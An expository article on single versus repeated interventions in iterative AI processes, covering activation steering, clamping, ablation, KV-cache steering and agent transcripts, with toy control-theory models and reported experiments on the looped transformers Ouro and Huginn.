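# Single and repeated interventions in iterative AI computation

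## What counts as a single or a repeated intervention?

Many AI systems produce their output by repeating one computation, each time on the previous result. A diffusion image generator starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and feeds its own text back in before choosing the next. People can try to change the outcome without retraining the model by intervening while the process runs. They can alter the numbers inside the network, edit the unfinished output, or send another message. A single intervention makes such a change at one step, while a repeated intervention makes it at several steps or at every step.

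Researchers differ on what counts as a single or a repeated intervention. "Once" can mean at one layer, at one token or in one turn of a conversation, and a change made once may continue to act for the rest of the run. Comparing single and repeated interventions therefore requires first defining what a step is in the process being studied and what each step passes to the next.

### Four processes and their states

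The state of an iterative process is whatever one step passes to the next. In a diffusion model, the state is the partly denoised sample, which can be text as well as an image. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) studies language models that start with a corrupted token sequence and refine all its positions in parallel over hundreds of steps. The network's activations, the numbers its layers compute, are normally discarded after each denoising step, so changing them affects the next step only through the sample they help produce.

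Most chatbots work token by token instead. Their architecture, the transformer, sends each token through a stack of layers, and in each layer an attention mechanism draws information from earlier tokens. The model keeps a key and a value for every earlier token in a store called the KV cache. The key governs how much attention the token gets, and the value is the information it contributes. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, proves that the cache is an exact internal state of the model. No token can draw on later ones, so a new token leaves every earlier entry unchanged, and the cache plus the new token yield the same next-token scores as a fresh pass over the whole text. In symbols, X(n+1) = φ(X(n), w), where X(n) is the cache after n tokens, w is the incoming token, and φ only appends. Later steps therefore never repair an altered cache entry.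 Discarding the cache and recomputing it from the text does erase the alteration, although any words the model chose under its influence remain in the text.

A third kind of repetition, recurrent depth, happens before the model produces a token. A looped transformer sends its hidden activations through the same layers several times. An ordinary transformer does not repeat a step in this way, because each layer has different weights. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, write the loop as h(r+1) = F(h(r)), where h is the hidden state and r counts the passes. Their definition requires a model to reuse shared layers on hidden representations along the depth of the network, which excludes denoising. Some looped models receive more than the hidden state. Huginn, for example, loops a block of four layers and receives a fixed representation of the original input at every pass.

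In an agent or a conversation, the state is the transcript. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the rule as h(t) = (h(t−1), a(t), x(t)), where h(t−1) is the old transcript, a(t) is the agent's latest action, and x(t) is the record the environment returned. The model's weights stay frozen. Mini-SWE-Agent, a small coding agent, follows this rule exactly and only adds to its message list. It is one of eleven agents whose source code *Harness Engineering* (2026) examines. Other loops keep less of the history. *Agent-R1* (2025), a framework for training agents, allows the environment to summarise or reorganise the history before the next step. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) studies loops of the form a(t+1) = LLM(P(a(t))), in which only the last output goes forward, wrapped in a prompt template P.

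These processes nest inside one another. Pakniyat distinguishes three clocks in a language model that uses tools: layers within a token, tokens within a stretch of text, and switches between writing and tool use. He criticises earlier control-theoretic work for mixing up the first two. Confusing them changes the count of interventions, because a push at one layer during every token of a reply is one intervention by the layer clock and hundreds by the token clock. Below, a "step" means one denoising step, one token, one pass through the loop, or one turn, unless another clock is named.

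### One update equation

All four processes fit the same form:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), x, u(t))

Here s(t) is the state, x is the part of the original input that the step can still access, and u(t) is the intervention, which is empty when nobody intervenes. F is the model's own step, including any random draw and, for an agent, the environment's response.

| Process | One step | State s(t) | What u(t) can change |
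|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Remove some noise or corruption | Partly denoised sample | The sample, or activations inside the denoiser |
| Token-by-token generation | Compute and append one token | Text so far and its KV cache | Activations, cache entries or tokens |
| Recurrent depth | Run the shared layers once | Hidden activations | Hidden activations |
| Agent or conversation | Act or reply, then record the response | Transcript | Messages, old or new |

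*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a review of work that joins control theory to language models, uses a version of this equation for text. Each step adds one token to the end of the sequence, either one supplied by the controller or, if it supplies none, one sampled by the model. The state therefore gets longer at every step, whereas the state in a classical control problem stays the same size.

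When a step receives the input x again, as in Huginn, it can recompute the original content and so undo an earlier change. This is called re-derivation. Whether a push fades or builds up depends on F, so it cannot be determined from the form of the equation alone.

### Ways to intervene

The commonest intervention on activations is addition:

h ← h + αv

where h is the activation vector, v is a steering vector and α is the strength. To find v, researchers often average the activations over examples that show a behaviour and subtract the average over examples that lack it. Ablation removes a direction instead. If v has length one, the product v·h measures how much of v the activation contains, and ablation subtracts exactly that much: h ← h − (v·h)v. A clamp sets the amount to a chosen value c, whatever the model computed: h ← h + (c − v·h)v. Ablation is therefore a clamp at zero.

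Zhu and Zhu (2026) note in *One Token Can Be Enough* that ablation is also an addition, with a coefficient that depends on the activation. But adding αv twice in a row, with no computation in between, moves h by 2αv, whereas repeating a clamp in the same way has no further effect.

Switching off a clamp also differs from setting it to zero. COAST, one of the methods Zhu and Zhu test, fixes the angle between the activation h and the vector v. They end the intervention by skipping the operation, because setting the target alignment to zero would still change the activation.

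The remaining interventions change text, either by editing a passage that the model has already produced, in a half-denoised sample or a transcript, or by adding a message that the model did not write. These interventions have no natural α. Reminders can differ in length, bluntness and placement, so studies of them mostly have to count messages.

### Schedules

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, separate the question of when to push from the question of how hard. They write the steered activation as h(t) + m(t)·α·v, where the gate m(t) is 1 at steps that receive the push and 0 elsewhere. Most schedules are then patterns of open gates over T steps, numbered from 0:

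| Schedule | Steps at which the gate is open |
|---|---|
| Once | One named step |
| First k | 0 to k − 1 |
| Last k | T − k to T − 1 |
| Interval | All steps between two chosen limits |
| Every k steps | 0, k, 2k and so on |
| Always | All |
| Triggered | Those at which a monitor's reading meets a condition |

The gate can also open at random. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) gives every position the same independent probability p of a push, so p = 1 is the "always" schedule. The strength can also vary while the gate stays open. Zhu and Zhu compare short bursts with a linear decay, α(t) = α₀·max(1 − t/K, 0), which reaches zero at step K, and with an exponential decay, α(t) = α₀·exp(−t/τ), which never reaches zero. For denoising, Zhou and colleagues multiply an overall strength by a weight between 0 and 1 at each step. They derive the weight from how fast the target attribute normally forms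 at that step.

A description of a single intervention is incomplete without its timing, because two experiments that both steer "once" may be quite different. Zhu and Zhu intervene at the final token of the prompt, before any of the answer exists. In denoising, there are more times to choose from and the choice matters more. In one small text diffusion model that Zhou and colleagues examined, topic was half formed about ten times earlier than sentiment, so a single intervention between those two moments comes late for topic and early for sentiment.

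Open-loop control follows a schedule fixed in advance, without measuring the intervention's effect. Feedback control sets the intervention's strength based on a measurement of the current run.

Researchers use these terms more loosely. Nosrati and colleagues class prompting as open-loop, but they call adding a steering vector at constant strength "state-feedback", although it is also open-loop by the definition above. Another method in their review, LiSeCo, does qualify as feedback because it checks the activation at each layer and computes a correction only if the activation lies outside a region that its designers marked as acceptable. Ablation and clamping are borderline cases because their schedule may be set beforehand, while the size of each correction depends on the activation.

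Triggers differ in how much of the run they use. One of the two gates that Eshraghi and colleagues propose checks only the current token and pushes if the token's alignment with the target falls below a threshold. The other also keeps a running average of recent misalignment, so a sustained drift triggers more pushes than a momentary dip. Agents can also have monitors. According to *Harness Engineering*, the coding agent OpenHands checks for five signs of being stuck, including a repeated action-observation pair.

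### Writes and reads

The number of times someone writes a change into a process can differ greatly from the number of times the process reads it. A user who tells an agent at the start not to delete files has written one message. If the transcript only grows, the model receives that message again before every action, so a run of fifty actions has one write and fifty reads.

Cache steering applies the same principle to activations. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, let the model process the prompt, then add a vector to the stored key and another to the stored value at one token position, in each layer:

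K* = K + c_k·S_k and V* = V + c_v·S_v

where S_k and S_v are steering vectors and c_k and c_v their strengths. Generation then proceeds with no further intervention. Every later token can attend to the altered entry, so an answer of 512 tokens involves up to 512 reads of one write. (By the layer clock, this "one-shot" method intervenes at every layer.)

Steering at every token produces far more reads than writes. Steering a token at one layer changes the keys and values that higher layers store for it. Each new token is steered too, and can also attend to every steered token before it. Steering 512 tokens therefore involves 512 writes and 130,816 pairs in which a later token can read from an earlier one. Belitsky and colleagues argue that effects accumulate in this way across layers and tokens, and that this makes continuous steering so sensitive to the choice of strength.

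Reads vary in degree, because attention may give an entry much weight or almost none. Some processes also don't keep their old entries. In denoising and recurrent depth, each step replaces the old state with a new one, so a write is read directly exactly once, and any further effect depends on what F carries forward. A transcript can lose entries too, when a summary omits the message or when the text outgrows the model's context window and the oldest tokens drop out. Counting what a person typed is misleading, as the loops in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* show. An instruction in the template P enters the process again at every step, so it is a repeated intervention even though its author typed it once. An instruction in the first input survives only if the model copies it into its output.

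### What a fair comparison holds equal

Suppose an experimenter pushes with strength α at each of 100 steps and wants to know whether a single push would work as well. If the single push also has strength α, the repeated schedule delivers 100 times the dose, meaning the total strength over all steps, and it may work better only for that reason. If the doses are equal, the single push has strength 100α, which may move the activation far outside the range that occurred in training. If the model then produces gibberish, the cause may be mainly the size of the push, not the fact that there was only one.

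Zhou and colleagues use a third standard in their theoretical analysis. They compare interventions with the same approximate total disturbance, ½·Σ c(t)·α(t)², where c(t) expresses how strongly a push at step t disturbs the model's normal output distribution. This total grows with the square of the strength, so concentrating the same summed strength in fewer steps generally increases it. If c is the same at all 100 steps, a single push needs strength 10α to match a push of strength α repeated at every step. The three standards therefore give single-push strengths of α, 10α and 100α for the same experiment. The squared form is an approximation for small pushes and becomes less reliable as the push grows.

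Attention complicates the sum further, because a push counts for more where later tokens attend more. Zhu and Zhu work out an exchange rate for a single attention head. Many pushes of strength λ, at a set of positions S, add roughly as much to the head's output as one push at position j of strength

β* = λ · (total attention on S) / (attention on j)

When all positions receive equal attention, the predicted strength β* follows the equal-dose rule, so 128 pushes of 0.1 correspond to one of 12.8. If position j alone receives a quarter of the whole set's attention, one push of 0.4 there is enough. Zhu and Zhu compared 128 steered tokens with one on OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, and β* gave the closest match in attention output of the strengths they tried. But the derivation holds all other activations constant, and in a real run repeated pushes change those too, so they do not use β* to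 choose strengths for their tests of behaviour.

Other designs avoid the exchange rate. Eshraghi and colleagues give every method the same strength per token and the same share of tokens to steer, so the dose also matches and only the choice of tokens varies. That design can compare sparse schedules with one another, but it cannot compare one push with a push at every token, because those steer different shares of tokens by definition. Zhu and Zhu instead retune the strength for each duration. They choose whichever of four candidate values gives the most control while the model retains at least 80% of its unsteered score on a test of general ability. Neither strength nor dose is then matched, and the study compares the best short intervention with the best long one that those four values allow.

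## When does one push last, and when must it be repeated?

A push lasts if later steps preserve the difference it made. To isolate that difference, suppose someone runs a process twice with the same input and the same random draws, and pushes only one of the runs. Let s(t) be the state of the pushed run measured from the unpushed one, so that s = 0 means the push has left no trace. In the simplest case, each step multiplies this displacement by a constant a and then adds any new push:

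s(t+1) = a·s(t) + u(t), starting from s(0) = 0

The equation is an illustration, not a model of any particular AI system, but it separates the main cases.

### Fading, persisting and growing

A single push of size u at the first step produces a displacement of u, then a·u, then a²·u, and after n steps a^(n−1)·u. The push fades if a is between 0 and 1, persists at full size if a = 1, and grows if a is above 1. Dynamics that shrink differences, as in the first case, are called a contraction. More generally, a component of any linear process that advances in steps decays if its multiplier has a magnitude below 1 and grows if the magnitude is above 1 (Gajic, *Linear Dynamic Systems and Signals*, 2003). A negative multiplier, which can result from too strong a feedback correction, also flips the sign of the displacement at every step.

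Now suppose the same push u arrives at every step. Each push has had a different time to fade or grow, so the displacement after n steps is a sum:

s(n) = u·(1 + a + a² + … + a^(n−1)) = u·(1 − a^n)/(1 − a), if a is not 1

When a is between 0 and 1, a^n shrinks towards zero and the displacement approaches u/(1 − a). This value is a fixed point, meaning that the next step leaves it unchanged. At that point, the process removes as much as each push adds. When a = 1, the displacement grows by u at every step, and when a is above 1, it grows faster and faster.

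| a | After ten steps: one push of 1, at the first step | After ten steps: a push of 1 at every step | Limit of constant pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.387 | 6.513 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | None |
| 1.1 | 2.358 | 15.94 | None |

At a = 0.5, the last four of the ten pushes produce 94% of the final displacement, so the first six have little effect on the final state. At a = 0.9, the displacement is still growing after ten steps and takes 22 steps to reach 90% of its limit.

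When a push must be repeated, the later pushes can be smaller than the first. To hold the displacement at a value c, someone can push by c once and then by (1 − a)·c at each later step, which replaces only what the process removes. Holding the displacement at 1 for ten steps takes a total dose of 1.9 when a = 0.9 and 5.5 when a = 0.5. When a = 1, the first push is enough. When a = 1.1, each later push must be −0.1, opposite to the first, to stop the displacement from growing. A clamp at c that acts at every step makes these adjustments automatically.

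In the standard control textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2006) call a fixed point an equilibrium point. It is stable if states that start close to it stay close, asymptotically stable if they also converge to it, and unstable otherwise. They define these terms for continuous-time processes, but the terms also apply to processes that run in steps. Without pushes, zero displacement is asymptotically stable when a is between 0 and 1, stable without convergence when a = 1, and unstable when a > 1.

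An altered entry in a KV cache resembles the case a = 1, although the attention it gets can vary. For denoising and recurrent depth, a has to be measured.

### Early and late pushes

The table above gives the repeated schedule ten times the dose of the single push. To compare schedules at equal dose, write the final displacement as a weighted sum of all the pushes:

s(n) = Σ a^(n−1−t)·u(t), for t from 0 to n − 1

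The last push has weight 1, the one before it has weight a, and the first has weight a^(n−1). Late pushes therefore affect the final state more under contraction, while early pushes affect it more under amplification, when a is above 1. The next table shows the displacement after ten steps for three schedules with a total dose of 1 and a fourth with a larger dose.

| a | One push of 1, first step | Ten pushes of 0.1 | One push of 1, tenth step | Ten pushes of 0.316 |
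|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.200 | 1 | 0.632 |
| 0.9 | 0.387 | 0.651 | 1 | 2.060 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.162 |
| 1.1 | 2.358 | 1.594 | 1 | 5.040 |

For the same total dose, ten pushes never outperform the better of the two single pushes. Spreading the dose is a compromise that is useful when nobody knows whether the process contracts or amplifies a push.

The last column instead uses Zhou and colleagues' squared standard to match the ten small pushes to the single push, with every step equally sensitive (10 × 0.316² is about 1). Repetition does much better by this standard. At a = 0.9 the ten small pushes move the final state twice as far as one late push, though at a = 0.5 the late push still moves it further. Repetition can therefore be worthwhile even in a contracting process, if large pushes do disproportionate damage and the contraction is slow.

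The rule about timing applies to the final state, which is what matters in an image generator. A chatbot's reader sees every token, so the displacement at each step may matter too. If a = 0.9, a push of 1 at the first of ten steps produces displacements that add up to 6.513 over the run, while the same push at the last step adds only 1. An early push can therefore affect the whole reply more, even though a late push affects the final state more.

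### A process with two outcomes

When a linear process contracts, no single push can have a permanent effect, because the process has only one place to settle. A process with several stable outcomes is different. As an illustration, take

s(t+1) = tanh(2·s(t)) + u(t)

where s is now the state itself and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Without pushes this process has three fixed points, at about −0.957, 0 and 0.957. Close to either outer point, each step shrinks a small displacement to about a sixth of its size. Close to zero, each step doubles it. Every negative starting state consequently ends at −0.957 and every positive one at 0.957. The set of starting states that lead to an outcome is that outcome's basin, and zero is the boundary between the two basins.

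Suppose the process has settled at −0.957 and someone wants the positive outcome. A single push of 0.8 moves the state to −0.16, which is still in the negative basin. The next steps take it to −0.30, −0.54 and −0.80, and it soon returns to about −0.957. A single push of 1.2 moves the state to 0.24, and the next steps take it through 0.45, 0.72 and 0.89 to the positive outcome. No further push is necessary, although the process contracts strongly around both outcomes. A single push lasts here if it moves the state past the boundary at 0, which requires a push of more than 0.957 from this starting point.

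Small pushes at every step have a different threshold. On the negative side, an unpushed step pulls the state back towards −0.957 by the amount

s − tanh(2s)

A constant push u brings the state to rest where this pull equals u. If u exceeds the strongest pull anywhere between −0.957 and 0, there is no such resting place and the state must cross. The pull is strongest where its slope is zero:

1 − 2·(1 − tanh²(2s)) = 0, so tanh(2s) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.707 and s ≈ −0.441

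The pull at that point is −0.441 + 0.707, or about 0.266, so constant pushes of 0.2 are too weak to overcome it. They hold the state near −0.673 however long they continue, and it returns to −0.957 when they stop. A hundred of these pushes add up to a dose of 20 but don't achieve what a single push of 1.2 does.

Pushes of 0.3 exceed the threshold and move the state past zero at the twelfth step, for a total dose of 3.6. If the pushes stop after the eleventh step, when the state is at −0.07, the process returns to its old outcome. Most of the delay occurs near −0.441, where the pull cancels most of each push and the state advances by only 0.034 per step. With pushes of 0.27, barely above the threshold, the crossing takes about forty steps, so an observer who gave up after twenty could wrongly conclude that steady pushing does not work.

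Pushing for too long also makes the state overshoot. If the pushes of 0.3 continue after the crossing, the state goes past 0.957 and settles at about 1.29. It returns to 0.957 once the pushes stop, because the new outcome no longer depends on them.

The same process can also show commitment, the point after which an attribute of the output is largely settled. If the process starts at 0.01, just inside the positive basin, a push slightly beyond −0.02 at the first step reverses the outcome. Reversing it takes a push of about −0.31 at the fifth step and about −0.92 at the eighth. The process amplifies small differences while the state is near the boundary and contracts them later, so a smaller push is enough to change the outcome early on. A late push still shifts the final number directly, but it moves the state to the other basin only if it is large.

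### Bounded pushes and bounded effects

Control theorists use input-to-state stability to describe processes that can withstand continuing disturbances. *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (2023) gives the definition for processes that advance in steps. The distance from the fixed point never exceeds the sum of two terms, one that depends on the starting distance and shrinks to zero, and one that depends on the largest disturbance. If the disturbances vanish, the state therefore returns to the fixed point. If they continue but stay bounded, the state ends up in a set whose size depends on that bound, as described in *Input-to-state Stable Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Realtime Feasibility* (2026).

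For the linear example with a between 0 and 1, the two terms are a^n times the starting distance and 1/(1 − a) times the largest push. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, derive the same kind of bound for steering a language model, counting its layers as steps. Their state is the average gap between activations on examples that have a desired property and steered activations on examples that lack it. If each layer, together with the steering, multiplies the gap by at most q, and q is below 1, then

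gap after k layers ≤ q^k · (initial gap) + (largest disturbance)/(1 − q)

With q = 0.9, the second term is ten times the largest disturbance. The bound is only an upper limit, and it does not imply that steering reaches its target. Nguyen and colleagues show that a gap generally remains if the disturbance settles at a nonzero value. They also replace each layer with a linear approximation, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that approximation is.

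Recovery from every single push does not guarantee a bounded response to repeated ones. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, draws this distinction between nonlinear systems and stable linear ones. A small example shows how it can happen:

s(t+1) = s(t) − s(t)/(1 + s(t)²) + u(t)

Without pushes, this process returns to zero from any starting state, though a displacement of 10 takes around fifty steps to disappear. The pull towards zero is strongest at s = 1, where it equals 0.5, and weakens further out. A push of 0.4 at every step moves the state to 0.5 and no further. A push of 0.6 at every step always exceeds the pull, so the state moves outward by at least 0.1 per step without limit. Testing a single push, however large, would not reveal this unlimited growth.

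Some processes are input-to-state stable only near a fixed point and only for small disturbances. *Input-to-State Stability of Newton Methods for Generalized Equations in Nonlinear Optimization* (2024) defines this local version for iterative algorithms, in which disturbances below a threshold keep the algorithm within a ball around the solution. The two-outcome process behaves similarly around −0.957. Pushes between −0.2 and 0.2, in any order and for any length of time, keep its state between about −1.18 and −0.67. Sustained pushes above 0.266 can switch the outcome, even though the state remains bounded because tanh stays between −1 and 1.

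### What the examples leave out

Real states have thousands of dimensions or more, and a push can fade in one direction while it persists in another. Directions can also feed into each other. Suppose two quantities follow

x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + y(t) and y(t+1) = 0.9·y(t)

Both multipliers are below 1, so any displacement eventually fades. But a single push of 1 to y raises x to 3.87 after nine steps before x begins to fall. A ten-step run would make this look like amplification. Nguyen and colleagues' condition rules out this temporary growth because it limits how much a step can stretch a displacement in any direction.

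Noise makes a fading push harder to detect. If a = 0.9 and each step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the state after ten steps has a standard deviation of about 1.1 across runs, while a push of 1 at the first step has shrunk to 0.387. Noise can also change outcomes. *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* applies the standard definition to bounded disturbances, but Gaussian noise is unbounded, so in the two-outcome process it would eventually move the state across the boundary without any intervention.

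The multiplier may also change from step to step, as it can in a diffusion model that handles different noise levels or in a transformer whose layers have different weights. The weight of a push is the product of all the multipliers that follow it. If the multiplier is 0.5 for five steps and 2 for the next five, a push of 1 at the first step ends as 2, one at the fifth ends as 32, and one at the tenth ends as 1. The best time to intervene in this run is therefore the middle, although the early-and-late rule would suggest the start or the end.

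Finally, the process may react to being pushed. Let a second quantity r accumulate a twentieth of the displacement at each step and act against the push:

s(t+1) = 0.5·s(t) + u(t) − r(t) and r(t+1) = r(t) + 0.05·s(t)

Without the accumulated correction r, constant pushes of 1 would hold the displacement near 2. With r, the displacement peaks at 1.73 after four steps, falls to 0.96 after ten, and approaches zero as the pushes continue. If the pushes stop after step 10, r moves the displacement to −0.16 at step 11, on the opposite side of the starting point.

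## What happens to an intervention when a model reuses the same layers?

A looped transformer runs the same weights at every pass, so an experimenter can change one pass, several or all of them and compare the results. Most of the evidence comes from two open models, Ouro and Huginn. An early change usually doesn't last in either model, though for different reasons.

### How Ouro and Huginn differ

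Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times before it produces a token. Its developers trained it to predict the next token at the end of every loop, so a reader can decode a word from each of the four end states. Each later loop receives only the hidden state from the previous loop, without the original input. This state holds a vector for every token of the text.

In Huginn-0125, two layers called the prelude encode the text once, and every pass through the four-layer core receives that encoding again. The core's state starts as random numbers, and two more layers, called the coda, turn its final state into a prediction. Huginn's developers varied the number of passes during training and scored only the final prediction. According to Le and colleagues, the developers also sent gradients, the signals that adjust the weights, back through at most the last eight passes. Training therefore didn't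 directly teach the model to keep information in its state for more than eight passes.

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) ran the same interventions on both models and on Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 distinct layers. They used 16 passes for Huginn.

### Swapping a concept inside the loop

To change what a model is computing, Wang and Reid need to know which direction in the hidden state corresponds to a given concept. They find it with the Jacobian lens, a tool that Gurnee and colleagues developed for ordinary transformers. The lens records how the activation at a later target layer responds to a small change at an earlier source layer, averaged over 1,000 passages of text:

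J = average of ∂h(target)/∂h(source)

If u is the output vector for a word, then Jᵀu, scaled to length one, is the direction at the source layer in which a small push most favours that word at the target. J is a linear average and becomes unreliable when the source and target are far apart, so Wang and Reid fitted separate lenses for the end of each Ouro loop and for the ends of Huginn's passes 4, 8, 12 and 16.

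The main test uses prompts whose answer depends on an intermediate concept. For example, a question may have one answer for France and another for Japan. The experimenters take the part of the activation along the direction for France, move it to the direction for Japan, and check whether the model now gives the answer for Japan. They call this operation a clamp. Because they apply it at every token position throughout a band of middle layers, a clamp in "one loop" is a single intervention only if each loop counts as one step.

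There were 192 trials, divided equally among countries, months, animals and numbers. Clamping Ouro in loops 2, 3 and 4 flipped 38% of the answers, close to the 42% that Wang and Reid obtained with Qwen. Clamping a single loop did less: 21% for loop 2, 29% for loop 3 and 25% for loop 4. Wang and Reid break down all of these results by category except those for loop 3:

| Ouro loops clamped | Countries (of 48) | Months (of 48) | Animals (of 48) | Numbers (of 48) | Total (of 192) |
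|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 0 | 73 |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 40 |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 48 |
| 2, 3 and 4, double strength | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 14 |

Clamping all three loops has the clearest advantage over clamping loop 2 alone, with 95% confidence intervals of 31–45% and 15–27%, respectively. The interval for loop 3 alone, 23–36%, overlaps with the interval for all three. Countries flip almost as often after one clamped loop as after three, so months and animals account for nearly all of the 33 additional flips from clamping three loops instead of loop 2 alone. Months could be harder to swap because their directions are more alike than those for countries, but this cannot be the whole explanation, since the directions for animals are nearly as distinct as those for countries.

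The three-loop clamp also writes at three times as many places as a single-loop clamp. Wang and Reid do not report a single-loop clamp at higher strength, so their test does not compare schedules at equal dose. A larger dose is not always better, however. In the last row of the table, the double-strength clamp in all three loops flipped only 7% of answers, far fewer than a normal-strength clamp in any one loop. The edit may have overshot, carrying the state past the target concept into a region where the later layers no longer compute the implied answer.

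### Why a clamp in one loop fails

In each trial, Wang and Reid recorded the ranks of the original and injected answers among all possible next tokens at the end of every loop. Without a clamp, the original answer reaches a median rank of 1 by the end of loop 2.

When only loop 2 was clamped, the injected answer in the failed trials rose to a median rank of 7 by the end of that loop, then fell to 44 by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. The later loops had derived the original answer again and undone the edit.

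Re-derivation cannot explain the failures in loop 4, because no loop follows it. The original answer already ranked first when loop 4 began, and the clamp raised the injected answer only to a median rank of 11. This resembles the late push after commitment in the two-outcome example. Ouro also settles early on ordinary text, where its top prediction after loop 3 matches the final one for 92% of tokens.

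Clamping loop 3 may have given the best single-loop result because only one later loop can undo the clamp and the answer is less settled than in loop 4. However, the intervals for the three single loops overlap, so their order is uncertain. In successful trials with all three loops clamped, the original answer fell to a median rank of 294. These medians come from trials sorted by outcome, so they describe successful and failed trials but do not by themselves establish what caused the outcome.

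A riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot shows how a model can re-derive a result without rereading the input. In loop 1, the lens shows only surface words such as "boots" and "footwear". "Italy", which is not in the prompt, appears in loop 2 and remains readable through loop 4. But when Wang and Reid used the lens to carry loop 2's state into loop 3, the component for Italy was only about a tenth of its actual value in loop 3. They infer that each loop converts its results into a form close to output words, and that the next loop encodes them again.

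Clamping one concept leaves most of the other information about the prompt in the state. The next loop can presumably use that information to recompute the original concept.

### In Huginn, only the last edit counts

The same test on Huginn gave the opposite pattern. Wang and Reid clamped three windows, each made up of the passes leading up to one of the lens's target passes. Clamping all three flipped 25 of the 192 answers. Clamping only the last window also flipped 25, with the same count in each category as clamping all three. Clamping only the second window flipped 5.

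The low total partly reflects Huginn's weaker ability, since it answered only 28 of 64 prompts correctly without any swap, compared with 42 for Ouro. In an easier test, the experimenters replaced a concept that Huginn was about to name, and the new one reached its top five predictions in 124 of 126 cases. A late edit therefore works when the model only has to report the result. But when the experimenters injected 97 concepts unrelated to the current computation, none reached Huginn's top 100 predictions at any injection strength, whereas Ouro ranked the injected concept first in 31% of cases.

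A different late edit improved Huginn's answers. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, let all the passes finish and then moved the final state further away from the first:

h′ = h(R) + ω·(h(R) − h(1))

Here h(1) is the state after the first pass, h(R) the state after the last, and ω the strength. With 32 passes, this raised Huginn's score on HumanEval, a test of writing Python programs, from 22.56% to 31.71%. The edit comes after the loop, so no later pass can reverse it. It also continues in the direction that the computation had already taken, whereas a concept swap has to displace an existing answer. (Counted in tokens, it is a repeated intervention, because Liu and colleagues apply it to every token the model generates.)

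### Removing a concept

Ablation tests whether a later pass can restore what an experimenter has deleted. Wang and Reid took the prompts that each model had answered correctly, removed the direction of the concept the answer depended on, and counted how many answers stayed correct. They then used the lens to find the ten word directions that together best reconstructed the state at each layer and token position, and repeated the test with those directions.

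| Directions removed | Answers kept, all loops or windows | Early one only | Last one only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, one | 30 of 42 | 42 of 42 | 32 of 42 |
| Ouro, ten | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Huginn, one | 17 of 28 | 28 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| Huginn, ten | 1 of 28 | 27 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

"Early" means loop 2 for Ouro and the second-to-last window for Huginn. In Ouro, removing one direction in loop 2 left every answer intact, which is consistent with the next loop rebuilding the concept. Removing ten directions left only 6 of 42 answers intact. Recovery therefore depends on how much of the state survives, and a test that removes only one direction can make an early intervention look harmless when removing more would have a large effect.

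As a control, Wang and Reid removed the directions of ten random words from all the targeted loops, and Ouro kept 37 of its 42 answers. This control removes the same number of directions as the original intervention but not the same amount of the state, because the original ten were chosen to reconstruct the state as well as possible. Some of the damage from the original intervention may therefore come from losing information in general rather than from losing the concept specifically.

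In Wang and Reid's experiments on Ouro, removing one direction in the last loop alone did almost as much damage as removing it in all three loops. The model kept 32 answers in the first case and 30 in the second. These counts support a narrower claim than their conclusion that ablations, like swaps, must span every remaining loop. Repetition matters for an ablation that starts early, because later loops can restore what it removed, but an ablation in the last loop needs no repetition. It is also easier than a swap there, because it only has to displace the old answer, while a swap must put a particular new one first.

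Even removing ten directions in the second-to-last window had almost no effect on Huginn. It recovered from a deletion that Ouro could not, which suggests that Huginn has another source for the missing content.

### Injection as a repeated intervention

That source is the encoding of the text, which Huginn's core receives at every pass. In one test of this, Wang and Reid left the hidden state alone and multiplied the encoding by a factor α from a chosen pass onward. At α = 0.75, at least seven of the eight prompts still produced their original next token. At 0.25 or below, none did, even when they weakened the encoding only in the last four of the 16 passes.

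The correct answer had a median rank of 11 up to pass 7. When the experimenters cut the encoding off completely at pass 8, the median rank fell to 2,749 and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. If the hidden state stored finished results, an answer already present at pass 7 should have survived, since the experimenters had not changed the state itself.

A missing input may simply disrupt the core, because it differs from anything in Huginn's training. To avoid this problem, Wang and Reid ran a second experiment in which they replaced the encoding, from a chosen pass onward, with that of another prompt of the same length that differed by one word. The core then had a normal input that did not match its state. They used three pairs of prompts, swapped each pair in both directions and varied the starting pass. In all 30 configurations the final output changed to the answer for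 the new prompt, even when the swap began at pass 12. The old answer faded within about two passes, and the new one ranked close to first within about four.

Huginn's answer depends on the input it keeps receiving and hardly at all on what it had computed a few passes earlier. A contracting linear process under a constant push behaves similarly, although Huginn's core is not linear. When the push changes, the process's resting point moves and the influence of its old state fades.

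The repeated injection maintains the content and also explains why an outside edit to the hidden state has to come late. A single early edit could last if it changed the prelude's encoding before the first pass, because every pass would use the changed encoding.

The strength of the injection can vary from pass to pass. In a common design, the model adds the encoding q to a scaled copy of the previous state. That copy amplifies the input if it points partly along q, and cancels some of the input if it points the opposite way. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) remove the part of the previous state that lies along q before adding q. The input then has the same strength at every pass, so the method amounts to clamping that direction. In models of 100 million to 1.6 billion parameters, it lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.3–1.4%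 compared with the best earlier scheme tested.

### Fixed points and confounded causes

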